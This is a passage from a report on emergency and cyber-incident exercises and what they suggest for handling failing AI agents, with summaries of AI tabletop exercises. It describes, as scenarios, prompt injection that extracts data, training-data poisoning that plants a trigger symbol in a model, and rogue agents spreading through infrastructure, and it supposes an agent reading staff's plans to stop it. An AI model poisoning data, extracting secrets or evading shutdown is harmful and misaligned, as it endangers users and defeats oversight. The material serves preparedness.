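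The Bank has been more open about other exercises. It published the findings of Waking Shark II, an older simulation of a state-sponsored cyberattack on investment banks and financial infrastructure. ITPro's *UK banks must work better together to ward off cyber attacks* reports that the main lesson was the need for better communication between firms. The Bank also published observations from a 2025 exercise in which clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, practiced dealing with a default. The recommendations in Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international* (2026) include small changes that another clearing house could make, such as using a common file format for auctions and relying less on e-mail.

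### Two security teams under attack

In August 2026, CISA published the results of red-team assessments at a water utility and an organization in the government services sector. The results show what can happen when defenders have to find an attack among their ordinary work. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that both organizations had asked to be tested. The red team attacked them at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

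At the government organization, the red team found a web application that still had its default password. They used it to send deceptive e-mails from a trusted internal address, gained access to four workstations and eventually reached every sensitive system they had targeted. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the security staff missed the intrusion among thousands of false alarms, many of which had a higher severity rating than the real alerts.

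The staff did examine some of the real alerts, but they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, so they marked the alerts as false. The organization had several security teams with different tools, and none could see what the others saw. Analysts had no written procedure for passing a problem upward, and when they were unsure, they waited. The red team read the security staff's e-mails to check whether anyone had noticed the breach. Nobody had, and the organization learned of it only when CISA reported it.

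The water utility's team isolated the first affected computers within minutes, investigated, and worked with the engineers to reinstall the machines before returning them to users. The red team had to continue under an "assume breach" arrangement, in which testers start as if an attacker had already got in. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, rightly gave the utility the better grade. Good coordination slowed the attack and exposed parts of it, but it couldn't make up for a password stored in plain text, and the red team eventually gained full control of the utility's network accounts.

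CISA concluded that security staff need "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy" and should not work in silos. Two organizations are too few to show how much of the difference came from coordination, since their networks and tools also differed. The comparison is still unusually informative because the red team could observe what staff did instead of asking them afterward, and leaving the organizations unnamed may have made it easier for CISA to publish embarrassing details. A tabletop exercise might have revealed that analysts had no procedure for passing on a problem, but probably not that the monitoring software ranked false alarms above real ones.

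### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Applying these findings to AI agents is an inference, because the exercises and assessments concerned human attackers. Every type of coordination failure they exposed has a plausible counterpart when an agent goes wrong:

| Coordination failure | Probable form with an AI agent | What an exercise could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Misread responsibilities | The company expects the model's supplier to spot harmful actions, and the supplier expects the company to do so | What can each of them see, and who is watching? |
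| Unclear authority | Several managers can complain about the agent, but none is sure of having the right to stop it | Who may stop it now without asking anyone? |
| Not knowing whom to call | The employee who set up the agent has changed jobs | Can the help desk find the current owner? |
| Broken or missing channels | The agent can read the mailbox or chat that staff use to discuss it | Where can staff talk without the agent having access? |
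| Technical and business staff out of step | Engineers stop the agent before anyone has arranged to do its work by hand | Who warns the people who depend on it? |
| Late reporting | Lawyers wait for the cause while the agent's errors spread to other companies | What can staff tell those companies in the first hour? |

The confusion between customers and suppliers applies most directly to AI agents. A company may rent the model from one supplier, the agent software from another and the computers from a third, possibly all through a reseller. The company's incident staff may never have read the contracts with these suppliers. The model's supplier might see more than a cloud provider, because the agent's requests pass through its systems. But it can't tell whether an address in the customer's database is wrong, and it may delete its records before anyone asks for them. The wholesaler should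 therefore find out in advance how to reach each supplier at night and what each has promised to do.

Unclear authority can also be a problem when someone needs to stop an AI agent. The analysts at the government organization waited because nobody had told them when to escalate or act. A support worker who sees an agent making odd changes is in a similar position, with less training. She may also worry more about stopping the agent wrongly than about letting it continue, since a manager will immediately notice if the support desk closes. A written rule that she won't be blamed for reasonably stopping the agent could matter as much as the technical means of stopping it.

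### What changes when the failure is an agent's

A shared picture of an incident is less useful when an agent acts quickly. At the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an agent would take about 11,700 actions in three days, the length of a Cyber Storm exercise. A situation report that people compile every few hours would be badly out of date before anyone read it. Staff therefore need permission to stop a fast agent before they assemble the full picture.

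An agent can make the second task easier, because its software can record every action it takes. Health officials during a hurricane had no such record and had to piece together fragments of information from many agencies. But thousands of log entries can overwhelm people, just as the flood of messages did in the pandemic. Someone has to know beforehand how to extract a short summary from the log, such as a list of the customers whose records the agent changed.

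The agent's credentials create a different problem. The red team in CISA's assessment could read e-mail at both organizations partly because neither had applied certain access controls to software accounts, although these controls were available for such accounts as well as for people. At the water utility, the team reactivated a disabled account that still owned an application with permission to read, write and send e-mail for every employee, and could then open every mailbox. Similarly, an employee might leave the wholesaler and lose her access while an agent she set up keeps its permissions.

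If an agent's broad access includes e-mail, it could read the staff's discussion of how to stop it. Even if it isn't hostile, it might treat a message such as "restore all the addresses" as an instruction and start making more changes. Staff therefore need a backup channel that the agent's credentials cannot open, and an engineer should check this by trying to open it with those credentials.

Ownership may be the largest difference. A department is usually responsible for a stolen laptop or an infected server. But a sales manager may decide what an agent does, an engineer may control its credentials, a supplier may update its model and another team may depend on its output. Each could honestly say that the agent belongs to someone else. Security staff would then face the same problem as the analysts who couldn't identify a system's owner and dismissed the alert. An agent's actions could be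 even easier to dismiss, because it uses a legitimate account and people expect it to be active at odd hours.

An organization can test for this without simulating a whole incident. A facilitator gives the help desk the account name from an alert, with no explanation, and times how long the staff take to find someone who is allowed to stop the agent and someone who knows how. If these are two different people, the facilitator can ask them to reach each other without e-mail.

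## Whether exercises improve the response to real events

An exercise can quickly reveal that the help desk doesn't know who owns an agent. The response to the next incident will improve only if someone then corrects the ownership record or the participants remember whom to call. Organizations have held exercises for decades, but there is little research on how often this happens because most researchers stop measuring when the exercise ends.

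### What researchers measure

Researchers often sort the evidence by the four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick introduced in 1959 for judging training programs: reaction, learning, behavior and results. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. People can enjoy an exercise without learning anything, and an employee who learns which colleague has the authority to stop an agent may still hesitate to phone that colleague at night.

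*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to exercises about treating large numbers of casualties before they reach a hospital. It found 13 studies from 2015 onward, from nine countries, that reported measurable outcomes. It added a category, applied learning, for performance scored during the exercise. Sorting simulated casualties correctly is better evidence than passing a quiz, but it doesn't show that the same person could do it at a real crash.

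| Level | What it measures | What it would mean for the wholesaler | Studies that measured it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants were satisfied | Staff say the session was useful | 10 |
| Learning | What knowledge or skill they gained | Staff can name the person who may stop the agent | 10 |
| Applied learning | How well they performed during the exercise | The engineer revokes a test credential within three minutes | 8 |
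| Behavior | What they did differently afterward | In a real incident, the engineer stops the agent without waiting for a manager | 2 |
| Results | What changed for the organization | The agent makes fewer wrong edits before it stops | 3 |

The evidence at the top two levels, behavior and results, is even weaker than these numbers make it appear. One of the three studies of results tracked how ready hospitals were for two years after an exercise. Another, from Sweden, counted changes such as a new simulation program and regular refresher meetings. The Swedish study also produced one of the two findings on behavior, that some participants had taken on preparedness jobs. Only one of the 13 studies followed people into a real emergency. Only one tested how long the learning lasts, and it retested participants after a week.

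Prashanth and colleagues argue that the lack of such evidence doesn't mean exercises fail, because disasters are rare and unpredictable and it is hard to trace the quality of a response to one training session. This is fair, but it isn't a reason to be confident that exercises work. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 papers and found that questionnaires were among the most common ways to evaluate an exercise. The review nevertheless states that exercises are without doubt an excellent way to improve disaster response, while calling for more rigorous evaluation.

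Companies deal with security incidents far more often than cities deal with bombings, so rarity is a weaker excuse for the lack of evidence in cybersecurity. Yet the research there is, if anything, less developed. Of the 14 papers on cyber and IT tabletop exercises that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only three dealt with assessing the participants. Six dealt with evaluating the exercise. These six relied mostly on discussions, surveys and participants' own reflections, and none reported a specific research method. None of the evaluations in the review followed trainees into a real incident.

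One of the 14 papers proposed a structured way to score players, in which observers rate whether each response is timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective. Vykopal and colleagues think such methods are rare because preparing an exercise by hand takes so much work that organizers have little time left for assessment. Their search covered only computing and engineering papers in one database, so they may have missed better studies.

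### The Manchester Arena bombing

The one study that followed people into a real emergency concerns the two Manchester exercises of March 2017, Elsa and Socrates. On May 22, a suicide bomber attacked a crowd leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and leaving another 116 in need of hospital treatment. Skryabina and colleagues asked the staff who responded whether the exercises had helped.

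The researchers ran an anonymous online survey between August and December 2017 and received 86 responses. Seventy-nine came from people who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing, and seven from people who had responded to attacks in London that year. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups were similar in age, experience and type of work. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises.

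People who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not. This was the only clear difference in the researchers' 18 comparisons. Chance alone might produce about one difference in that many comparisons, but this one was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups rated their own performance about equally, and 92% of those with exercise experience said their main role had been clear, compared with 90% of the rest. In each group, 79% of those who answered said they had followed their organization's plan.

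The operations-based exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had done hands-on work that night. Of the eight who had attended both exercises, five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. That gap is much smaller, but eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

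The interviews are better evidence that the exercises mattered. One interviewee had learned from the exercises to keep operating rooms free for head injuries, which "changed my decision making on the night". Staff at one hospital had found small problems with the blood supply and fixed them before the attack. The new plan for distributing casualties was still unfinished in May, and one interviewee believed that health services would not have dared to use it without the results from Socrates. Because of the plan, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take.

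These benefits would have reached everyone in the hospitals, including staff who had missed the exercises. Some of those staff told participants they were glad to have had them there. A survey that compares the two groups within the same health system can't detect an advantage that both share, so finding no difference in performance doesn't show that the exercises were useless.

Still, the study can't prove that the exercises caused a better response. Nobody assigned staff to the exercises at random, so the people who attended may have been keener or better prepared to begin with. Those who thought the exercises had helped may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The respondents judged themselves months later, and the researchers had no independent measure, such as how long each patient waited for surgery, and no similar city without exercises to compare with Manchester.

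The study by Skryabina and colleagues depends on what people said about themselves, so their description of the findings as "strong objective evidence" is too generous. Three of the five authors worked for the government department that ran the exercises, although they did not help deliver them. Prashanth and colleagues, who rely heavily on this study, agree that it cannot establish cause.

The circumstances were also unusually favorable, because staff had rehearsed a similar attack only eight weeks before the real one. The scenario in Socrates was a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport. One interviewee panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found the card listing their tasks and worked "like clockwork". The interviewee couldn't say whether this would have happened six months after the exercise. A tabletop exercise will probably help a company less if its agent fails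 a year later and in an unfamiliar way.

### Lessons that nobody acts on

The Manchester hospitals fixed some problems within two months. Many organizations do not, so after-action reports often repeat the same findings, as CISA's did after the Cyber Storm exercises in 2022 and 2024.

*Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Southworth, Chalmers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 staff of Public Health England, the agency that led much of England's public health work during the pandemic. Many said that earlier exercises and emergencies, including the response to Ebola, had already shown that the agency had too few staff, trained them too little and struggled to move them to where they were needed. One manager said this lesson had come out "over and over again" without anyone really addressing it. Others would have liked easier access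 to the Ebola reports, because they were setting up the same kinds of teams from scratch.

Early in the pandemic, the agency created a team to collect lessons as it went along. Staff welcomed this, but some thought the team had too few people and too little support from senior leaders. One interviewee could not tell whether anybody was acting on the lessons or just adding them to a list. The interviews took place in the second half of 2021, while the government was replacing the agency, partly because of its performance. Staff therefore had a motive to blame a lack of resources. They had less reason to admit that the agency had known about the problem for years, so that part of their account is more believable.

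An American exercise anticipated the pandemic more closely. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of events called Crimson Contagion, which ended with a four-day functional exercise in August. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu virus out of China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise started at day 47 after that case, when the scenario's forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

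Much of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the problems the exercise found. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments, and it would have needed more than $10 billion in new funding immediately. The United States could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same supplies. States didn't know which channels to use to request information from the federal government. HHS and FEMA kept their information in different systems and sent separate briefings to the White House, so people were unsure which were official.

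A draft of the report was ready in October 2019, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). The final version is dated January 2020. By March 11, when the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the administration had done little about many of the lessons, HuffPost reported, also citing the Times.

Some of these problems were too big to fix in seven months, because mask factories take longer to build and only Congress could provide the money or change the law. But officials could have quickly agreed on a single briefing for the White House. HHS also restricted the report to people with a need to know and told them to keep it in a locked container, which probably didn't help. The report became public in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

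Crimson Contagion is therefore good evidence that an exercise can find real weaknesses, but it also suggests that finding them may change very little. The health officials who ran it lacked the power to fix the most serious ones. A company can fix weaknesses more easily, because the director who could authorize an engineer to stop an agent can attend the exercise and sign the rule the same week.

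In *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) suggest more ordinary reasons why lessons disappear. They interviewed 23 managers in Iran's health system who had designed, run or evaluated exercises. The managers complained that leaders saw drills as a performance, that organizers wrote no plan for correcting problems, and that experienced people left without passing on what they knew. Iran's health system has its own difficulties, such as political appointments, but these three problems could arise in any country. Staff turnover is a particular danger for a company with AI agents, because the only employee who remembers what an exercise revealed about an agent may also be the one who set up that agent.

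### Two responses without a rehearsed plan

CISA has published accounts of two incidents, one of them its own, in which organizations that skipped exercises seem to have had problems that a rehearsal would have prevented. We would expect such problems if exercises help.

The first account (CISA, 2025) concerns a large, unnamed federal agency. On July 11, 2024, attackers broke into one of the agency's servers through a software flaw that had become public 11 days earlier. The security team noticed them three weeks later and contained the attack. The agency then asked CISA to check whether the intruders still had a way in.

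The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency could not give CISA's investigators remote access to the system that collected its security logs, so at first they could not see all the evidence. They also had to wait for an internal board to approve their monitoring software before installing it. The agency had not tested its plan for a long time, and CISA believes it could have discovered these obstacles with a tabletop exercise.

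This is plausible, because a facilitator would only have had to ask how an outside investigator would read the logs. It is less clear how much harm the obstacles did. CISA doesn't give the length of the delay, and the agency had already contained the attack when the delay began. The three weeks in which nobody noticed the intruders probably did more harm, and they had other causes. The security team missed an alert on July 15, and one of the servers had no protective software. Even without an exercise, someone who read the response plan carefully might have noticed that it didn't mention outsiders.

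CISA's own incident came to light on May 15, 2026. A contractor had copied internal files, including passwords and the keys to some of the agency's cloud accounts, to a public page on GitHub, a website for sharing code. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the security news site that alerted CISA, reported that the files had been public for almost six months. CISA published its account on July 9, according to Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach*.

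CISA writes that it acted "within moments" of hearing about the leak. It had the page taken down, disconnected the affected systems and removed the contractor's access. But its playbook for security incidents did not cover GitHub or cloud services, so staff had to write one early in the response. Replacing the keys also took longer than they expected because many systems depended on those keys. KrebsOnSecurity puts the delay at more than 48 hours for the cloud keys and many of the other leaked secrets.

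The company that discovered the leak had trouble reporting it. A researcher there wrote to the contractor, then used a CISA form intended for flaws in other people's products, and finally went to a reporter. The company's system had also sent nine automated warnings, which went unanswered. It sends these to the account that published the data, so the contractor may have been the only person at CISA who received them. CISA was lucky that the first person known to have reported the leak wanted to help, though it found no sign that outsiders had used the keys.

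Two years after running a Cyber Storm exercise about attacks on cloud services, CISA still had no cloud playbook of its own. Running exercises for others evidently doesn't prepare an organization unless its own technical staff rehearse too. A tabletop exercise about a leaked key would almost certainly have exposed the missing playbook as soon as someone asked for it. It might not have exposed how slowly the keys were replaced, because engineers would have had to try replacing them to find out.

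Two accounts of organizations that struggled can't show how much rehearsal helps in general. Organizations that cope well without rehearsing have little reason to write about it, and CISA recommends exercises to everyone, so it is inclined to see a missing exercise as a cause. The accounts are more useful for suggesting things to try in an exercise, such as having a supplier's investigator request an agent's logs or replacing every credential the agent uses.

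### Relationships and familiarity

Exercises may help people respond even to an incident that looks nothing like the scenario, because participants learn one another's names, jobs and habits. Supporters reasonably cite this benefit in response to the lack of evidence on outcomes, since a quiz or satisfaction form at the end of the day won't measure it.

One person interviewed in Manchester said that people in a huge hospital may never meet and have no idea what their colleagues do, and that the Socrates exercise had changed this. Another arrived on the night of the bombing, recognized people from the exercise and thought, "okay, we've done this. Let's get on." At Public Health England, staff who described good communication during the pandemic credited good relationships, some of which existed beforehand. Participants in Cyber Storm IX also found it easier to get help where they already knew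 someone.

Knowing the right engineer beforehand could matter more in an agent failure than such relationships do in a pandemic, because people have time to get to know each other during a two-year response but not while an agent is making 40 wrong edits a minute. These relationships also help when the planner guessed the wrong failure, which is an advantage because agents can fail in so many ways.

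However, people can also meet without an exercise. A support lead and an engineer who have lunch together every month may know each other better than two people who once sat through the same scenario. Relationships also disappear when people change jobs. Supporters can't use this benefit to excuse every disappointing result, because researchers could measure it quite easily. They could ask staff before and after an exercise whom they would call about an agent, check whether the answers are right, and count how many calls staff need to reach the right person in a later drill.

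### A trial with unannounced drills

Researchers can test whether exercises work without waiting for a disaster. Prashanth and colleagues suggest repeating scenarios, giving people new decisions to make some time later, and auditing how they handle routine work. A randomized trial would provide stronger evidence, because chance would decide who takes part and keen organizations would be unlikely to all end up in the same group.

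Suppose 150 companies that use a software supplier's support agent agree to join a study, and researchers randomly assign 50 to each of three groups. Companies in the first group each hold a two-hour tabletop exercise about an agent that corrupts customer records, then fix what they can. Those in the second hold no exercise but receive a list of the gaps that the exercises most often exposed, with instructions for fixing them. In the third, the same kinds of staff spend two hours reading their company's response plan and answering questions about it.

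Six months later, every company gets an unannounced drill. A test copy of the agent starts making wrong edits to dummy records, and somebody posing as a customer phones to complain. Managers have agreed to the drill but don't know the date, and one person at each company can call it off if a real emergency occurs. Software records when staff first open the change log, when somebody with authority orders a stop, and when the system first refuses an edit. In a randomly chosen half of the companies in each group, the agent sends files to the wrong people instead, to test whether practice with one kind of failure helps with another.

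The number of companies needed depends on how much their times vary and how large an effect the researchers want to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ (ln r)²

Here n is the number of companies in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their times, and r is the ratio of the typical time in one group to that in another. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If about two-thirds of companies take between half and twice the typical time, σ is roughly 0.7. The researchers would need about 16 companies in each group to detect a halving of the time, and about 47 to detect a cut of one-third, such as from 30 minutes to 20. Comparing the two kinds of failure separately would require more companies.

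If the companies that held exercises were no faster than those that had only read their plans, it would be hard to keep recommending exercises as a way to speed up the response. If they were faster, but no faster than the companies with the list, most of the benefit would come from fixing known gaps, and organizations could fix those gaps without holding an exercise. A clear lead over both groups would suggest that people gain something from playing through a scenario together that they can't get from a document. The researchers could offer the exercise to the other 100 companies after the drills, which would make it easier to recruit them.

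## What exercises on AI incidents have found

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that on AI incidents. But since 2024, organizers have published accounts of exercises in which an AI system was part of the crisis. The accounts range from a full after-action report to a set of slides. Most of the players were specialists or officials who discussed an invented situation with people from other organizations.

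The scenarios' writers also decided what the AI system would do, whereas in some war games AI models play a side. These exercises can show how people and institutions respond, such as when players can't agree on who is in charge, but an agent that spreads around the world in the story shows only what the writers considered plausible. The published findings often combine the two kinds of result, so readers have to separate them.

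### CISA's two exercises in 2024

In June 2024, CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a four-hour session in three modules. In the scenario, hackers had found a way past an AI agent that an organization had customized to defend its e-mail system. The players practiced limiting the damage and sharing information about the attack.

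This agent fails by missing an attack, not by paying the wrong supplier or deleting files, so much of the response would be the same as for any other break-in through e-mail. The newer problem is working out why the agent let the hackers through. If the organization's own changes are to blame, probably nobody else is at risk, but if the fault is in the underlying model, every other customer of that model needs a warning.

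CISA's two AI tabletop exercises focused mainly on information sharing. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists their objectives, which include finding out what companies and governments need to tell each other and where their response plans fall short. The second exercise was set in the financial services sector, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft playbook.

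CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It says about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook through the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with the information. This guidance addresses a complaint that participants in Cyber Storm IX made two months before the first AI exercise.

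However, the playbook is about cybersecurity, and CISA's announcement doesn't mention agents that cause damage without an attacker. Suppose the wholesaler's agent misreads an instruction and deletes the customer database. There would be no intruder whose methods other companies could look for, and perhaps no flaw that a supplier could patch. The wholesaler would know where to send a report, but it might wonder whether CISA wanted one, and it would still have to work out for itself who is allowed to stop the agent. CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency addressed much of this 21 months later, in their October 2026 practices.

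The two exercises are weak evidence about how well people respond. CISA has made the first scenario public, but its descriptions of the series don't mention any mistakes by players. Neither do the representatives of five companies who praise the playbook in the announcement. The exercises clearly helped CISA write the playbook, but we can't tell from CISA's publications whether they exposed the kind of confusion that Cyber Storm did.

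### Seventy companies at a French summit

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a larger exercise on February 11, 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that it involved 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, 70 companies, and 50 facilitators and observers. The organizers put a mix of AI, security and crisis specialists in every room, along with two facilitators, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security.

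In the scenario that ANSSI gave the facilitators, attacks on one AI supplier's models harm two of its customers. A finance company uses an office assistant, built on the supplier's open-source model, to summarize e-mail and search documents. Attackers exploit a published flaw in the model and use prompt injection to extract confidential data. A hostile state has also secretly corrupted the training data of another of the supplier's models, which monitors security cameras at an airport. When a particular symbol appears on camera, the model behaves erratically, and a false alarm leads to an evacuation.

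ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* summarizes the players' answers to 11 discussion questions. Most agreed that the first step was to disconnect the affected system from the internet but leave the power on, because switching it off could destroy evidence. That is sound advice for a machine the company owns. If a supplier runs the agent on its own computers, the customer can't disconnect them, but it can still revoke the agent's credentials and ask the supplier to keep the logs.

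Repairing the system looked harder. A company can usually patch faulty software, but retraining a model is expensive, and an update may disrupt customers' own adjustments to the model. The players suggested strengthening the filters around the model, switching temporarily to another model, or making a targeted adjustment to the faulty one. An organization may therefore stop its agent within minutes and then have no safe version to restart for weeks. ANSSI recommends planning how staff will do critical work by hand in the meantime.

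The players also found it hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. They wanted a mixed team to investigate, since a security analyst may not recognize a malfunctioning model and a data scientist may not recognize an intruder. The two professions also had trouble warning each other about AI flaws, because security bulletins about them are hard for data scientists to use and AI researchers who discover new flaws often have little contact with security teams.

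ANSSI's summary contradicts itself on how much crisis plans need to change to cope with AI. It first reports that they need a significant overhaul, then concludes a page or so later that organizations only need to add AI to the plans they have. The players probably disagreed, and the summary seems to include both answers. The second is more convincing for most companies. The wholesaler, for example, already has people who handle a failed delivery system or a data leak, so it would be foolish to build a separate team for the agent.

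ANSSI wanted the exercise to spread good practice and get AI and security specialists talking, so nobody measured how well the players responded. Experts could have given most of these answers in a seminar. The gap between the two professions is the finding that depends least on the scenario, because it would exist however the airport's cameras behaved. Each room held people from many companies, so the exercise couldn't show who at a particular company can authorize disconnecting an assistant.

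### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The most detailed public account is *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, an American research organization. It describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The scenario is part of a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

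Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

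The scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

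### What the players disagreed about

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to also discourage China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its cooperation.

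RAND's writers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, so an argument about attribution was almost certain. The best responses also ruled each other out in every group, which the design did not guarantee. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to identify the source of an AI attack quickly.

The players also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An ordinary company can do the same. For example, the wholesaler's players revoke the agent's credential before they know the cause.

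Players in two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. They agreed that the government should have its messages ready, although it is hard to draft a message before deciding what to tell people to do.

In the second turn, players tried to guess what the agents wanted so that they could communicate with them. This part of the exercise was not very informative, because the agents existed only as a few lines in a briefing. The writers had given them no known motives and did not have them speak.

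### What the players lacked

All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign, to act quickly. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an attacker might disable a switch that relies on software. Two groups considered what the government could have done beforehand, and their members worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

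The players also wanted specialists who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, trace its owner and judge whether its attack was accidental. Many noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies, so the government might have to borrow them. The players also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China for discussing rogue agents. They wanted a way to fight back as well, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

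Every group proposed to coordinate with companies, other governments and civil society on a large scale, but in only one group did anyone point out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks this would require. Organizations in Cyber Storm IX ran into a similar problem when their main communication channel failed during the exercise. Experienced people can overlook the same problem in a much stranger scenario, which suggests that planners should raise it deliberately.

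Other gaps are less certain. The players didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. But they had only two hours and no preparation, and a real committee would have staff to ask, so the players' ignorance doesn't prove that the government lacks the information. Comments from officials who have held these jobs deserve more weight, but the results don't show whether the group of officials and the group of mostly junior analysts wanted the same things.

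Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario, which RAND's writers decided. The team chose to emphasize a loss of control because the possible harm is so large, while acknowledging that nobody knows what form such a loss would take. The players' pessimism is a fair reaction to the scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely.

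### What RAND recommends

Smith and colleagues stop short of endorsing everything the players asked for. They present the requests as areas where the government could invest or do more research, and they include plans for five tasks:

- informing the public;
- arranging international cooperation;
- shutting down vulnerable infrastructure;
- continuing to develop AI defenses during an attack;
- setting rules for fighting an autonomous opponent.

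RAND's next step is to repeat the scenario with changes. Players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or might defend infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. Others might critique a finished playbook.

This is a good plan because it would test whether the things players asked for help them. If a group that knows the culprit from the start still can't agree on a response, faster attribution is less useful than the first four groups believed. RAND would need several runs of each version, since two groups of a dozen people can easily reach different conclusions for reasons unrelated to the change. The results would still be about decisions, so they couldn't show whether real investigators could identify a rogue agent in time.

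RAND has applied the format to other dangers. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five exercises to examine how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says on its web page that it has run hundreds of simulations, so the 14 sessions behind the two *Infinite Potential* reports are a small part of that work.

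### Senior officials in three European countries

In a later set of exercises, senior officials playing Cabinet members considered what a government should do when criminals misuse a model it helped pay for. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials in each. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

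In the first turn, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so it has some influence over the company. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone can download and run it, and the government loses its influence because there is no longer a single company to persuade.

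The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine problem, which left less time to respond. They wanted to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. This fits the dispute over severity in Cyber Storm IX. A written threshold would help, but people would still argue about whether the facts meet it. A company could make the decision easier by basing the threshold on something staff can count, such as more than 20 wrong records in an hour.

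Acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Similarly, an operations director who persuaded the board to buy an agent may be slower to stop it than someone who never wanted it. This is a good reason to give the engineer on duty the authority to stop it too.

The officials also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and concluded that governments need independent experts. This conclusion is sensible, but they were steered toward it because the scenario included no trustworthy alternative. UK AISI, which helped develop the exercise, is the kind of independent government evaluator they asked for. The players' preference for giving specific, practical information to those most at risk, over broad warnings or silence, depends less on the scenario's design.

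These officials would run a national response, so their confusion matters more than that of people playing their roles. But neither turn of the exercise involves an agent that exceeds its instructions. FlowGPT does what criminals ask, and the officials have to work out how to govern a dangerous tool.

### In-Q-Tel's role-play

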